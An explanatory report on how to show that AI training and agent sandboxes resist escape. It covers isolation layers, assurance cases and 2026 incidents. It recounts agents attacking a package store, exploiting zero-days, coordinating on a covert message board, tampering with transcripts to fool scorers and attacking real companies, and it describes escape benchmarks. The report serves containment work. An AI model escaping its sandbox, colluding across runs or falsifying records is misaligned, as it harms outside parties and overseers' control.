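# What evidence shows that AI training and agent sandboxes resist escape

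## What is an AI sandbox, and what has to be shown about it?

An AI sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools, networks and credentials an AI model can reach. Developers use sandboxes when they train and test models, and also when models do everyday work as agents, using tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Computer scientists have long confined programs they did not trust, but an agent is harder to confine because nobody wrote its next command in advance. In the summer of 2026, two leading AI developers and a British government institute each reported that models under test had acted against real outside systems. In two of the three cases, the models did so from environments their operators believed to be sealed. These reports raise the question of what a developer would have to show before anyone should trust a sandbox.

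The model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, usually sit on separate machines outside the sandbox. The sandbox holds only the computer on which the model's commands run. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this arrangement in Inspect, the testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The framework stays outside the sandbox and sends in each command the model requests, so nothing runs inside unless the framework starts it. But the framework also receives the results, which makes it a possible target too, and AISI is considering how sandboxed agents might attack Inspect's code.

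Developers need sandboxes in training because current models learn partly by trial and error. The developer sets a task, lets the model attempt it on a working computer, and rewards success. Each attempt is called a run, and a large developer may make millions of them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in a technical report on the July 2026 incident that each run, in both training and testing, had its own small environment with a command shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. Training adds a risk because any behavior that raises the score becomes more likely in later runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor for training sandboxes that the company, which makes the Claude models, had to modify so that training would not reward a model for evading it.

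A sandbox matters most when other protections are off, as they often are in capability tests. To learn whether a model could help a criminal break into a network, a developer has the model try to break into something before release, when nobody yet knows how capable it is. Released models come with classifiers, programs that read the exchange between user and model and block prohibited activity such as malware development. Testers often switch these off because a blocked attempt would not show what the model could have done. OpenAI ran its hacking evaluation ExploitGym without production classifiers for that reason. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the same reason for the same practice, but adds a condition: "That is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." Hacking tests also strain the sandbox more than ordinary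 work does, because they reward persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, and testers repeat them many thousands of times.

Making a model better behaved does not remove the need for a sandbox boundary. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, distinguishes a model's alignment from the limits placed on its actions. An aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intend, can still carry out a dangerous action if nothing around it limits which actions are possible. If the machine blocks that action regardless of motive, even a model under an attacker's influence cannot carry it out.

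### The parts of a sandbox

AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from accessing the machine that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls what the model can contact.

The most common building block is the container, a group of processes that the operating system gives a private view of files and the network. Containers start quickly and use few resources. However, all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel, or in the software that starts containers, can therefore expose the whole machine. Rashidi cites one such flaw from 2024, since patched, in runc, a program that many agent sandboxes depend on. The flaw was unrelated to AI, but sandboxes that relied on runc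 had it too.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. To escape, software that takes control of that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the layer beneath it that divides up the real hardware. AISI recommends virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs its code in one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists six isolation mechanisms for Cowork, two of which are outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if an agent took full control inside the virtual machine.

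Outbound network rules determine which addresses a sandbox can contact, often through a list of approved addresses. In a case that an outside party disclosed to Anthropic, Claude followed instructions hidden in a file and sent a user's documents to an attacker's account at an approved address, Anthropic's own. The network rule allowed the traffic, as designed, because the destination was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants access to every function behind it, which adds those functions to the attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker could act on the system.

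Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a program's right to use something. They are safest outside the sandbox, where the model can't read them and so can't leak them. A shared service is a system that many sandboxes are allowed to contact. The usual example is an internal store of software packages, which lets a run install the tools it needs without contacting the public registries. Every sandbox can reach this store, and the store may be able to reach the internet to fetch packages, so it could give a sandbox an indirect route out.

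### How boundaries fail

People use "sandbox failure" for at least four different events, and the evidence that would warn of one may be useless against another.

An escape, in the strict sense, exploits a flaw in the sandbox's boundary. During OpenAI's tests in July 2026, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine on which its sandbox ran, which means host isolation failed. Having the model itself attack the boundary under close supervision, before the real test began, could have exposed the flaw. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to run this check without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

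An open path is a route out of the sandbox that somebody left by misconfiguration, so the model can use it without an exploit. Anthropic used the phrase to describe what it found when it reviewed its own hacking tests. Its prompts told Claude that there was no internet access, but the machines had it because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. A later scan by Anthropic counted four incidents, all in evaluations that the same partner had built. Expert attackers probing the hypervisor would have missed this fault, because the route out did not depend on breaking the hypervisor. Trying to connect to the outside from every configuration before the evaluation started would have exposed it, and that check takes little effort.

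An agent can escape indirectly through a shared service even when the container and network rules work as intended. OpenAI's outbound controls stopped an agent that tried to connect directly, but agents then reached the internet through a zero-day (a flaw unknown to those who could have fixed it) in the package store. The assumption that the store would only deliver packages was wrong. To test that assumption, a developer has to treat the store as part of the boundary, attack it from inside a sandboxed run, and restrict what the store can contact.

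An agent can do harm with the access it was granted, without breaching its sandbox. In the summer of 2026, AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access to measure what they could do with it. Some used it against real people and organisations, and one of them tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* correctly states that no model escaped its sandbox, and the sandbox would have passed an isolation test. But AISI had not reassessed what a newer model could do with that access, and it was not monitoring the runs as they happened. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

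These categories can overlap. The documents that left through Anthropic's approved address could count as an indirect route or as misuse of granted access, depending on whether one goes by what the rule permitted or what its writers intended. This ambiguity is a reason to write down what a permission is for.

Sandboxes can also fail to isolate agents from one another, even when nothing escapes to the outside. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had communicated through an unsanctioned channel over one week in July. Two months earlier, other agents had left one another notes in the package store. They exploited no vulnerability and used credentials that OpenAI had issued to them for ordinary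 downloads. AISI saw something similar on the open internet, where one agent's public messages led later agents to the accounts it had left behind. Such communication lets a discovery in one run spread to thousands of others. It also makes the statistics less reliable, because runs that learn from each other are not independent trials. A developer can check whether sandboxes can communicate by leaving a harmless mark from one and searching for it from another.

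### The assurance case

Because a sandbox can fail in so many ways, test results do not settle much until someone explains how they bear on the conclusion. Safety engineers do this in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to its evidence and assumptions. They usually call it a "safety case" when the claim is about safety. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the parts. A claim asserts a property of something, such as that a train is safe. Evidence establishes facts that bear on the claim. An argument is the rule for inferring a claim from evidence or from smaller claims. Side claims state the assumptions, and defeaters record reasons why any of this might be wrong.

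One example is the claim that no run in a certain sandbox can connect to the internet. The evidence might be a log of connection attempts, all of which failed. The argument is that if every kind of attempt fails in the test, none will succeed in use. This assumes that the engineers tested the same configuration that is in use. A possible defeater is that somebody changed a network rule after the test.

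*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* divides defeaters into two sorts, and the division is useful here. 

A rebutting defeater, as that 2021 paper defines it, is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a run that did connect. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it to be false, such as a test that tried only one of the several protocols a computer can use to send data. For sandboxes, undercutting defeaters deserve more of the effort, because rebutting ones tend to turn up only after the boundary has failed, and sometimes not even then. Of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, the two that the company could reach had not noticed.

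Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), want the case itself to record the defeaters and how they were handled, and they use those records to judge how much confidence the case deserves. People who want a system approved are reluctant to look for defeaters and record them, so Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend that people from outside the developer join the search, with the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning.

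What the case must establish depends on the decision it supports. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, where the decision is whether to fund more work. The argument is therefore only that a sound case for deployment would be possible once the planned controls exist and the evidence from them meets its objectives, not that the agent is safe to deploy. A developer about to start five million runs needs to establish much more.

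### Why "the sandbox is secure" is not a testable claim

Someone who claims that a sandbox is secure, without specifying what the claim covers, can count every day without a breach as support and dismiss any breach as outside the claim. Claiming that no model will ever escape by any route is no better, because a finite number of tests cannot establish that and a single flaw refutes it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only within stated constraints. Sandbox claims belong in the second group. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a template for them: a given system has a certain property over the tests actually run in a given sandbox, with a stated uncertainty and under listed assumptions, interventions and methods of measurement. Any conclusion about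 use outside those tests holds only as far as the assumptions justify it. Singh et al. insist on distinguishing the tests that could have been run from those that were, a difference often blurred in reports of successful testing.

For a boundary that has to hold in daily operation, the claim needs five terms.

A claim that a sandbox resists escape has to name the model, because evidence from a weaker one may not carry over, as AISI found with internet access. It also has to name the configuration. At OpenAI, network rules were stricter for some workloads than others, so a result for one was weak evidence about another. The claim needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what it can do and what it must be stopped from doing. Singh and colleagues divide this into the actor's goal, knowledge and capability, the path it takes, the boundary it crosses, the component it targets, the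 consequence, and a record of the control that should stop it, including the remaining risk. The claim also has to state the period it covers, since software and models change, and a tolerated failure rate, because a developer that tolerates no failures could not honestly run the cluster.

That last term causes some confusion because two probabilities are involved. The claim itself includes a probability, that failures occur in no more than a given share of runs, and the confidence is the probability that this claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If forecasts of sun all day have been right 19 times in 20, one can have 95% confidence in such a forecast for tomorrow. A developer can make a very strong claim with modest confidence or a weaker claim with more confidence. *Assurance 2.0* gives an example of the weaker kind, with 95% confidence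 that a system's reliability is better than 99.9%.

### An invented cluster

An invented example helps show what each kind of evidence contributes. A developer runs a cluster with 50 sandbox configurations and 5 million runs a month. No sandbox has internet access, and all of them share one package store. A monitor reads the runs' actions and network traffic and can stop a run. The scale is realistic. Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs in its first review, and the first automated pass in its later review sent 9.2 million transcripts on for closer reading. Each configuration in the example averages 100,000 runs a month, though in practice a few would account for most of the runs and some would see very little use.

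The developer might claim that, over the next twelve months and in the 50 configurations on record today, a named model with its safeguards off will reach a system it has no permission to reach in at most one run in 60 million. Under the threat model, the model is trying to escape, can find zero-days, and may learn from earlier runs. At 5 million runs a month, that limit works out to one failure a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the model could do once outside, and is not purely an engineering question.

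Assuming that the model is trying to get out keeps the boundary independent of the model's good behaviour. The assumption may seem uncharitable, since the agents in the 2026 incidents were mostly trying to finish their tasks, but AISI concluded from its incident that containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its limits.

No single test bears on the whole of this claim, so the developer splits it into six:

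| Sub-claim | What has to be true | A defeater to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Host isolation | No run gains control of the machine beneath its sandbox | An unknown flaw in the kernel or hypervisor |
| Network | No configuration permits a connection to anything except the package store | One configuration of the 50 still carries a rule from an earlier task |
| Credentials | No run holds a credential that works beyond its own task | All runs use the same password for the store |
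| Shared services | The store delivers packages and does nothing else for a run | A zero-day in the store, which can itself reach the internet |
| Separation between runs | No run can pass information to another | Runs can write to the store as well as read from it |
| Detection and shutdown | The monitor notices a failure of any other sub-claim, and the run stops before harm follows | The monitor covers only a sample, or staff see an alert and let the run continue |

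The table has no separate row for harmful use of granted access, because this developer grants agents almost no access. In the cluster, the only granted access they could misuse is the package store. If the developer later let some configurations browse the web, the top claim would no longer be about isolation alone, and another sub-claim would have to cover what agents do on the web.

The first five sub-claims concern prevention, and they share one allowance of failures. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their separate chances. The developer can therefore stay within one failure in 60 million runs by dividing the allowance equally and limiting each sub-claim to one failure in 300 million.

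Detection and shutdown is a different kind of claim because it concerns what happens after something else has gone wrong, and it depends partly on people. In June 2026 a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about one of the hacking evaluations, and responders traced the activity correctly, but the staff on call advised that the run need not stop. Monitoring also requires access to activity inside the sandbox, which strong isolation makes harder. Anthropic found that the virtual machine around Claude Cowork kept out its customers' own security software. The monitoring records must also be beyond the agents' reach. Greenblatt reports that agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs to help pass off cheating as success. Singh and colleagues consider corruption of the evidence as serious a threat as escape, since it can make a failing boundary look sound.

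### The weakest-link rule

Suppose the developer has gathered evidence on all six sub-claims, and it is good for some and thin for others. What may it conclude about the whole? *AI Sandboxes* proposes a rule. Reviewers grade the evidence on each necessary support as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong, and the claim as a whole gets the lowest grade among them. In symbols,

L(D) = min e(d), over all d in Rel(D),

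where D is the claim, Rel(D) is the set of supports whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument, and e(d) is the grade of the evidence for one of them. Where the public evidence is too thin for a grade, the reviewer treats it as Absent. For containment, Strong requires a tested boundary and a tested way of intervening. Moderate means that the protection is documented and plausible but that validation is incomplete.

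In one of the paper's examples, agents do well on simulated websites and tools. The tests are fully recorded and repeatable, so observability and reproducibility are both graded Strong. But the claim that the agents are safe to use with real accounts is graded Absent overall, because it requires evidence that permission controls would contain an agent with real authority, and the tests provide none. The tests still support the narrower claim that the agents complete tasks with the tools they had in the test.

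Singh and colleagues apply the rule to fifteen dimensions of evidence, one of which is containment. It also applies to the cluster's sub-claims, because the top claim needs each of them. Suppose the evidence is Strong for host isolation and the network, Moderate for credentials and for detection and shutdown, and Weak for shared services and for separation between runs. The top claim then rates Weak. Another month of attacks on the hypervisor would not change that rating, and neither would work on the package store alone, because both Weak sub-claims have to improve. The rule is a good guide to where the next month's effort should go.

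Using the minimum as a measure of overall confidence can be too lenient. Suppose the developer could put numbers on its evidence and had 95% confidence in each of the six sub-claims. The minimum is 95%, but the top claim requires all six to hold. Joint confidence is about 74% (0.95⁶) if the doubts are independent, and 70% if they never coincide. Barrett and colleagues did the reverse calculation for part of a case about cyber misuse, in which seven components all had to hold. They needed about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, and they doubted that anyone could reach such figures for judgments about uncertain future events. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their grades are an ordering, not probabilities of safety, and that grading every sub-claim Strong does not prove that the sub-claims together are enough to support the top claim. The grades also miss interactions between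 sub-claims. For example, a shared password for the package store might look like a minor weakness under credentials but still make failures possible under shared services and separation between runs.

The rule is too strict when a claim has more than one source of support. If each container in the cluster runs inside its own virtual machine, host isolation holds as long as either barrier holds. Strong evidence about the virtual machine can therefore support the claim even when the evidence about the container is weak. Judging the claim by the weaker evidence would penalise the developer for adding a barrier. Barrett and colleagues make a related point about their own calculation, whose result might improve where several diverse arguments support the same claim.

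Reading the rule carefully avoids this mistake, because Rel(D) contains only supports whose individual failure would be fatal, and when there are two barriers, neither qualifies alone. Singh and colleagues allow such compensating controls, but the added control needs its own evidence and earns no credit for independence if it relies on something the first control also relies on. Two barriers are often less independent than hoped. Singh and colleagues also forbid reviewers from dropping a support from the set because its grade is inconvenient. The final grade therefore depends heavily on who lists the necessary supports, but it does not show how they chose them. In the cluster, running each container inside a virtual machine would add a second barrier between the container and the host. It would not protect the package store, which every run could still reach and for which the evidence would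 still be Weak.

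## What did the 2026 incidents reveal about developers' evidence?

If the developers in the 2026 incidents had written down sub-claims like those for the invented cluster, several would have been false from the start. The evidence against those claims was usually already in somebody's logs, but either nobody had looked at it or somebody had and drew too mild a conclusion.

Developers started looking for incidents late. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI linked its agents to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and disclosed this the next day. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its records on 23 July. Google heard about its case from an outside evaluator later that month, and AISI caught its incident on 28 July through general security monitoring. One of Anthropic's incidents dated back to January, so the lack of reports in the first half of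 the year was poor evidence that sandboxes were holding.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI believed that a run in its research environment could install software packages but had no other route to the internet unless its workload included one. It based this belief on the environment's design, which had an internal package store and separate rules for outbound traffic. OpenAI says it chose this balance between security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. But the design was not evidence of what a model could do by attacking the store.

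The first warnings came from training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files from the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. After working at it for a long time, the agent attacked the package store to try to get online, but failed. Four days later another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking whether anyone had it. Other agents soon began finding such notes and adding their own.

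On 26 May agents reached the internet through the store, helped by information from the notes. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed prohibited internet access. In assurance-case terms, OpenAI now had rebutting defeaters for two sub-claims, on shared services and on separation between runs. The route stayed open while OpenAI trained the research model that later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. That training included runs in the leaky sandbox, which would later have to contain the model. When OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had increased as training went on. Some of that probing had earned reward.

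By 26 June, agents in the hacking evaluation ExploitGym had administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised the alert the next day, but the on-call staff let the run continue. They knew that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network, but they apparently had no written condition that this finding violated. If "no run can pass information to another" had been a requirement for keeping the evaluation running, they would have had to stop it based on what they already knew.

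Agents kept control of the store for another week, until their traffic knocked it offline late on 4 July. This time responders recognised an administrator-level compromise. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI rebuilt the store, revoked the password that many workloads had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to the store's developer. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident-response leaders did not yet realise that agents had been communicating, although responders had described the message board in June.

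Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, on the evidence that OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about. Its timeline also records three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store. About 35 hours after those failures, agents were back on the internet, and they went on to exploit a different, previously unknown flaw in the store. The three failures showed that some requests no longer worked, but the decision to restart depended on whether a persistent model could find one that did. The way to test this was to have the same model attack the rebuilt store under supervision, with as much time as it would have in the evaluation.

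Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice. When Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data had been affected. OpenAI discovered that agents were responsible only after a 19 July alert about a different intrusion, by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that those agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Detection therefore depended partly on luck, and on a tool that the agents could have interfered with.

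OpenAI could have predicted which runs were likely to put pressure on the sandbox's boundary. No model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason longer. OpenAI could easily have compiled a list of never-solved tasks from earlier results and used it to decide which runs to watch. Removing those tasks would be a worse option, because some may be solvable but very hard, and a developer measuring a model's limits would want to keep them.

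### What the outside investigators could confirm

METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their August report, as Greenblatt presents it, mainly covers 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90% joined quickly.

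A reviewer who read a few randomly chosen transcripts might well have seen nothing wrong, because most agents never used the board. The agents that did find it behaved alike, so the 700 cases were closer to one event than to 700 independent failures.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of the record. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, aimed at fooling the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed altered the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Either way, a transcript is weak evidence of what an agent did if the agent can influence what gets recorded.

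OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, and the effectiveness of its safeguards and the events in training in May were out of scope. The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. To test whether their data were complete, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The July counts therefore have good independent support, but OpenAI is the only first-hand source for the warning signs of May and June.

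### Anthropic and its evaluator

Anthropic believed these tests ran without internet access because of an understanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, an Israeli company that builds and runs security evaluations for several AI developers. Neither company knew about the open path to the internet until Anthropic's review in July.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. Four of those runs attacked the same organisation. Finding the incidents took a day. Anthropic concluded that validating every internet path before the evaluations began, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped it find the problem sooner.

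The first of those checks is much stronger. Anthropic had mostly been reviewing a sample of transcripts after the fact, which shows what models did with an open path but is a slow way to discover that the path exists. The six runs were among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random tenth of the transcripts would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and one who read a hundredth would have had a 6% chance. One attempted connection from each configuration would have revealed the open path, because it was there whether or not a model used it.

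Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how a test came to target a real company. The firm's engineers invent company names for their scenarios and check that no such company exists, but in one scenario they missed an obscure website with the same name. Most models attacked the simulated target as instructed, but a handful went after the real one. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. It adds that the incidents usually came after hundreds of steps, in logs full of suspicious activity because the models had been told to attack. Irregular fairly explains why monitoring is hard, but not why nobody tested the network connection.

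Irregular's account is also narrower than that of its customer, Anthropic. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The Record noted that Irregular gave no total, referring only to "several" cases and "a handful". Outsiders therefore cannot check the incident rate.

Anthropic's first count of incidents was too low. To save time, it had used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed some. Staff found the missed runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR. These runs contained the January incident, which raised the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The first review's weakness is easy to repeat, because reviewers had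 to know which runs could reach the internet to decide which transcripts to read, and Anthropic had been wrong about which runs could.

By the end of August, Anthropic had acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. In the spring, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and it had been using its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. But that work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and while it was under way, Anthropic's models were attacking real companies from evaluation environments it didn't cover. Anthropic later searched its internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox, though models had exploited various misconfigurations without compromising anything outside.

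The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noticed the signs but concluded again that it was in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. In July Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the model that stopped was the newest. Its September assessment was more cautious. When researchers reran the research model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so the decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also regretted using its models' written reasoning to make strong claims about what they believed.

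### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had attacked an outside organisation during a test by Irregular. According to the Reuters report carried by The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had inadvertently given the model internet access. Irregular replied that this was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed and involved no sandbox escape. The companies agreed on the cause. Meta had relied on its evaluator's configuration, and a trial connection would have exposed the error. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also asked how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

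The Gemini case became public in September, when *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's model had broken into three companies. The break-ins happened in May, and Irregular told Google about them in late July, according to *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (TechRadar, 2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model had guessed credentials for websites it treated as part of the test, and that it stopped in all three instances. Gemini too got out through an open path, because a fault in the test environment had left internet access on.

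Some press coverage blurred that point. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* said the models escaped through the same flaws that had let out OpenAI's models. OpenAI's report traces the Hugging Face incident to OpenAI's own research environment and to zero-days in the package store. A developer who thought both incidents had the same cause might test its network connections, find them closed, and not examine its package store.

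### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI had deliberately opened its network so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. Its mistake was to carry over its risk judgement from earlier models.

The evaluation comprised 122 runs of seven models. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules, but in others the agent misbehaved despite having all the instructions it needed.

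A short pilot with someone watching would very probably have exposed the problem. At a rate of one in five, ten Mythos 5 runs would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one such case, if runs fail independently. That assumption is only roughly true here, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them. AISI discovered the problem after three days, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. It then stopped every run within an hour.

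### Ordinary failures or a new kind of attacker?

Many of the people closest to these events regard them as ordinary engineering failures. Irregular blamed human oversight, as CyberScoop reported in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, and argues that its case reveals nothing notable about any particular model because the real website was so poorly protected. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, granted that AI was making real advances in offensive security but urged colleagues to keep a sense of proportion. Much of OpenAI's report can be read the same way, since it describes a password shared too widely, a store with too many permissions, and an alert that led to no action.

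Others see a new kind of attacker. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the Hugging Face breach the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system planning and carrying out such an attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators described it as a major warning shot and possibly the last. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* discusses the attack in terms of practical container security. Its author was barely surprised that flaws can be chained together, but much more surprised by how good agents already are at finding the chains.

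One way to decide between these views is to ask whether standard precautions, taken in time, would have been enough. They would have been for Anthropic, Meta and Google, because with the network closed as intended, the models would have had no real companies to attack. Anthropic's later finding of biased reasoning and recklessness raises serious concerns about its training, but it does not change what was wrong with the boundary. The AISI case is mixed, since the institute chose an open network but had not seen the deception before. The events at OpenAI in May and June also look ordinary, since any security team would recognize intruders exchanging notes on its servers as a problem.

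The restart in July fits the ordinary account less well. OpenAI did roughly what a competent team does after a break-in: it found the flaw, repaired it, told the vendor and resumed work. That would have kept most attackers out for more than a day, but it failed against thousands of runs that kept working on the problem and could pool what they learned. Greenblatt reports that the agents reached milestones that none would probably have reached alone, in part because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A threat model with one attacker in each sandbox leaves out this cooperation, as does an assurance case that examines each sub-claim separately, since agents combine weaknesses.

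Each account is right about some of the year's incidents, and they call for different evidence. To guard against ordinary failures, a developer needs to run simple checks on every configuration, including those a contractor runs. To guard against a collective of capable agents, it also needs to assume that a repair will hold only until the next flaw is found, and to test the repaired boundary with the model it is about to run. Irregular expects that better use of existing safeguards would prevent most incidents like its own today, but that this may stop being true as models improve.

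The table sets each incident against the sub-claims from the invented cluster.

| Incident | Sub-claim that failed | What the belief rested on | Check that would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to 5 July | Shared services, credentials, separation between runs, detection and shutdown | The design of the package store, then a lenient reading of the June alert | Attack the store from inside a run, and search it for files that are not packages |
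| OpenAI, 7 to 20 July | All except the network rules, which blocked a direct connection | Repairs to the known flaws | Have the same model attack the rebuilt store before the restart |
| Anthropic, January to July | Network, detection and shutdown | An understanding with Irregular | Try to connect to the internet from every configuration |
| Google, May | Network, detection and shutdown | Irregular's configuration | The same connection test |
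| Meta, disclosed in August | Network | Irregular's configuration | The same connection test |
| AISI, July | Separation between runs, detection and shutdown; agents also misused access they had | A judgement about earlier models | Run a supervised pilot with each new model |

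## What can escape tests show?

Telling a model to break out of a sandbox tests whether it can, but not whether it would try without being told. OpenAI could have gathered this capability evidence before restarting its hacking evaluations in July by telling the same model to attack the rebuilt package store and measuring how far it got. To gather propensity evidence, testers give a model ordinary work with a way out nearby and see whether the model uses it. Headlines can easily obscure this difference. In a test that Futurism described in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview attempted an escape after a simulated user told it to.

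### Known flaws, planted on purpose

In March 2026, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, the first systematic test of whether models can break out of containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks. In each, the model gets a command shell inside a container and has to read a file on the machine outside. The model is told that it is in a container and should get out, but not which weakness the designers have left. The tests include no monitoring for intruders, so the model doesn't need to avoid detection.

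The tasks cover three layers of the container system. Four concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the runtime, which starts each container and sets its privileges, and six concern the kernel. Security researchers had documented all of these weaknesses before the test, and the designers used a working solution to confirm that each task was solvable. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, from under ten minutes for an obvious misconfiguration to an hour or two for the hardest kernel flaws. Two other experts rated them independently and broadly agreed.

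A model that succeeds in this test has escaped its container, so the designers put the container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws, which serves as a second sandbox. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* adds that the institute keeps another set of tasks private, partly to protect the integrity of later tests.

In the first round, each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The strongest models usually escaped from containers that had simple misconfigurations, of the kind found in developers' tools and hastily built test systems. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. Across all tasks, they succeeded in about half of their attempts, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose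 weights anyone can download.

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Many attempts cost around a dollar. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes at a small budget does not rule out an exploitable flaw. A developer that tests a sandbox with a small token budget and then uses it for long runs has tested it against a weaker attacker than the sandbox will face.

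During development, models also found four unintended ways out. Two used default credentials left in the virtual machine, and two used known flaws in the old kernels, which the designers had chosen because they contained the intended flaws. The team discovered these escapes by reading transcripts of successful attempts, and then closed them. Since specialists who built each sandbox around one intended flaw missed others, a developer's list of the weak points in a busy production cluster is unlikely to be more complete.

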